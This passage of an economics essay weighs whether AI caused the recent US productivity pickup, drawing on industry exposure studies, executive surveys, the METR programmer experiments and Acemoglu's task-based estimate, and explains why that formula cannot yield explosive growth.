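AI does not fit well as the cause of the recent pickup in productivity growth, because output per hour was already growing faster in 2023, when hardly any firms could have been getting much out of AI. In a regular Census Bureau survey of hundreds of thousands of American businesses, 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI,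 and that AI's own effect on national productivity has been small, though they think it will likely be large eventually. AI could account for more of the growth in 2025 and 2026 than in 2023, but only if whatever raised growth in 2023 faded just as AI's contribution grew.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared industries using six measures of their exposure to AI. One measure in his CSIS article, *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, is built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted which industries' workforce growth slowed after 2022, or which industries had faster productivity growth up to 2024.

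Surplus staffing did predict the slowdown in hours. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and the industries that kept the most surplus workers later slowed their hiring the most. Letting surplus workers go raises output per hour, but a firm can do this only once, so Luck expects the gains to fade. He adds that output grew by about 5% a year in the boom of 1995–2000, whereas since 2022 it has kept to its earlier pace while growth in hours slowed.

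The comparison with the 1990s is weaker evidence than the test of industries, because AI that replaces workers might well show up first as slower hiring. Luck replies that investment in such AI should then have made capital grow faster, but capital growth slowed. His explanation also can't hold indefinitely, because firms will eventually finish shedding the workers they hired before 2022, and output per hour was still growing by 2.4% a year in late 2026. His industry data stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much work by themselves.

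The information sector, which includes software publishing, looks more promising. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that the sector's productivity has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually did before, and much faster than productivity in the rest of the economy. Tedeschi had found that industries with high AI use were already ahead before the pandemic. That explains why those industries lead, but not why productivity in the information sector is growing faster than it used to.

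But the sector is small. If it produced 6% of business output and its productivity growth rose by 5 percentage points, national growth would rise by 0.3 points. Estimates for all industries also depend on the method. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* finds in its main model that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but the results are less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

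### Outside the United States

Companies almost everywhere can buy the same AI tools, so if AI were behind the American pickup, we would expect a similar one in other countries where firms use AI as much. The World Bank figures given earlier instead show world productivity growth falling from an average of 1.4% a year in the 2000s to about 0.8% in the 2020s. A column reprinted in OODA Loop's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* does find strong recent growth in both Britain and America. But British figures deserve even more caution than American ones because Britain's main employment survey has had serious problems with low response rates.

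The world average is a weak test, because it includes many countries that use little AI and several that suffered from war, debt or expensive energy. Surveys that use the same questions for firms in several rich countries are more useful.

### What executives report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They asked how much each firm used AI, how it had affected the firm over the previous three years, and what the executive expected over the next three.

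About 69% of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity. More than two-thirds of executives regularly used AI themselves, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

They were more hopeful about the next three years, expecting AI on average to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. These figures are consistent, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people means about 1.5% more output per person. A 1.4% gain over three years adds a little under half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. If every business achieved it, American productivity would grow at about the rate of the late 1990s.

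Executives who report no effect from AI are giving a judgment rather than a measurement. Few managers could tell whether a 1% rise in sales per worker came from AI, a better sales team or luck. The executives' answers are good evidence against large effects in most firms, which managers would surely have noticed, but not against small ones.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Fortune (2026), citing Federal Reserve research, reports that the gains executives perceived from AI were larger than those researchers could measure from company revenue. The researchers attribute the difference to delay, but it is just as possible that executives overestimated the gains.

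Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes a study that found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity, but did find one between productivity and layoffs that firms attributed to AI. The link with layoffs is weak evidence about AI, because a firm that lays people off usually raises its output per remaining worker for a while, whatever reason it gives.

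The surveys differ on how common AI is partly because they ask different questions. The Census Bureau's figure jumped from about 10% to about 18% in November 2025, when the bureau began asking about use in any part of the business instead of only in producing goods and services. Its sample also includes many small firms. Its results on jobs resemble those of Yotzov and colleagues. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their employment, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

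### How much time AI saves

Experiments on single tasks usually find much larger gains. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found productivity gains of about 30% in two particular uses of AI, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy.

The best-known negative result comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In early 2025 it gave 16 experienced programmers a total of 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

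METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included zero. The comparison had also become harder, because many programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger. The first result is therefore a poor guide to what programmers gain from AI now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

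Results also vary with the task and the number of AI tools people use. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) said that quality can stagnate or get worse when a task is beyond the AI's abilities or when people rely on it too much. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers. Those who used up to three AI tools said they were more productive, but productivity dropped sharply among those who used four or more.

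Few workers use AI for most of what they do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a representative sample of Americans which of their tasks they used it for, and call adoption "widespread but shallow". In a great many occupations and tasks, some workers use it, but in most of these fewer than half do. This leaves plenty of room for growth even without better AI, if the other workers could gain as much as those who already use it.

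In an earlier round of the same survey, in August 2025, American workers reported spending 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI and saving time equal to 1.6% of all hours worked. The St. Louis Fed compared this saving with national productivity, which Rogelberg reports had grown by a cumulative 1.9% more than expected since ChatGPT appeared. The two numbers are close, but the extra growth began before many people were using AI, so the match may be a coincidence.

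Time that workers save does not always become output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). People who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out effects larger than 1%. Some workers may have spent the saved time on other tasks, and some on longer breaks. Rogelberg also cites a Stanford study of 200,000 American households in which AI made online chores such as travel planning 76% to 176% more efficient. People spent the time they saved with friends or watching television, which made them better off but did not raise GDP.

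### From time saved to national output

Suppose a bakery spends 5% of its costs on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The bakery's total costs fall by 20% of 5%, or 1%. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that the same arithmetic holds for a whole economy if markets are competitive and the change is small:

gain in TFP = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

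Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who studied computers in manufacturing, applied this to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied four numbers:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the labour cost of each of these tasks by 27%.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving on each is about 14.4%.

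Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total to 0.53%, because AI would probably do less well on tasks where success is hard to define or measure.

These inputs are now mainly of historical interest. The 27% is the average of two early experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40%, and in the other, an older AI assistant helped customer service agents resolve 14% more problems an hour. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, whose results may have little bearing on language models. Acemoglu expected AI to profitably automate 4.6% of tasks by about 2034, but by 2025 Americans were already using AI in more than 4.6% of their working hours. Using AI for an hour is not the same as automating a task profitably, but the comparison suggests that his estimate was too low.

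In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different inputs, drawn from other studies. They found that AI could raise productivity growth by 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The median is ten times Acemoglu's result. AI would have to affect 47% of the economy, instead of 4.6%, to reach it with his cost saving of 14.4%. The formula favours neither side of the debate, since almost all of the disagreement is about its inputs.

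If AI saves 1.6% of working hours and workers receive 52.7% of business output, costs fall by about 0.8%. Spread over the three years from ChatGPT's release to late 2025, that is a productivity gain of just under 0.3 percentage points a year, provided that people used all the time they saved to produce something. A gain of that size is compatible with both Brynjolfsson's view that AI has begun to help productivity and Slok's failure to find an effect.

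For the next few years, we can use the scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues, described in the section on whether growth must rise gradually. A productivity gain of 120% on a task, for example, means that the same work takes 1/2.2 of the inputs, a cost saving of 55%. The table compares the results:

| Inputs | Share of economy affected | Cost saving | Total gain in TFP | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
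| Acemoglu, ten years | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel's median, ten years | 47% (implied) | 14.4% | 6.8% | 0.7 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, four years | 4% | 26% | 1.0% | 0.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, four years | 12% | 36% | 4.4% | 1.1 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, four years | 30% | 55% | 16% | 4 |

The GDP gains in their own model are larger, up to 32% in the extreme scenario. The formula includes only TFP, not the extra investment that higher productivity leads to.

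The modest scenario is close to what workers' reports imply for the recent past, and most official and academic forecasts are near it or below. According to Fortune (2026), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth, for a total of 1.5% by 2035. The executives' forecast of 1.4% more output per worker over three years is a little higher. The extreme scenario would require AI to affect more than seven times as much of the economy as in the modest one, and to save twice as much on each task, by 2030.

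### Why the formula cannot produce explosive growth

Neither of the two numbers in the formula can exceed 100%, so the largest gain it can give is 100%, which would require AI to affect every task and make all of them free. Over ten years, that gain is growth of about 7% a year. The formula therefore cannot give growth of 30% a year for ten years, which would multiply output by nearly 14.

The limit comes from applying a formula for small changes to a very large one. A 90% saving on 90% of the economy would cut total costs by 81%. If people kept buying everything in the same proportions, the same inputs would then produce more than five times as much, instead of the 81% more that the formula gives. Spread over ten years, that is growth of about 18% a year. Growth of 30% a year for a decade would require costs to fall by about 93% across the whole economy, which is close to full automation.

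A corrected formula would still leave out the two feedback loops in the argument for explosive growth. It takes the number of workers as given, so output from digital workers is never reinvested in building more of them. It also takes the pace of invention as given, so AI never speeds up the research that improves AI and everything else. Without these loops, AI raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Acemoglu knowingly left out AI's possible effects on science, arguing that they were unlikely to be large within ten years.

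He assumed from the start that the feedback loops would not operate, so his low estimate is not evidence that they are weak. That assumption is sensible for estimating what AI will add while it does a limited share of the work and people do nearly all of the research. Someone who expects explosive growth in the 2040s could accept his estimate for the 2020s. But the productivity figures are not evidence for explosive growth either, because even if AI had caused the entire pickup since 2019, it would have added only 0.8 percentage points a year.
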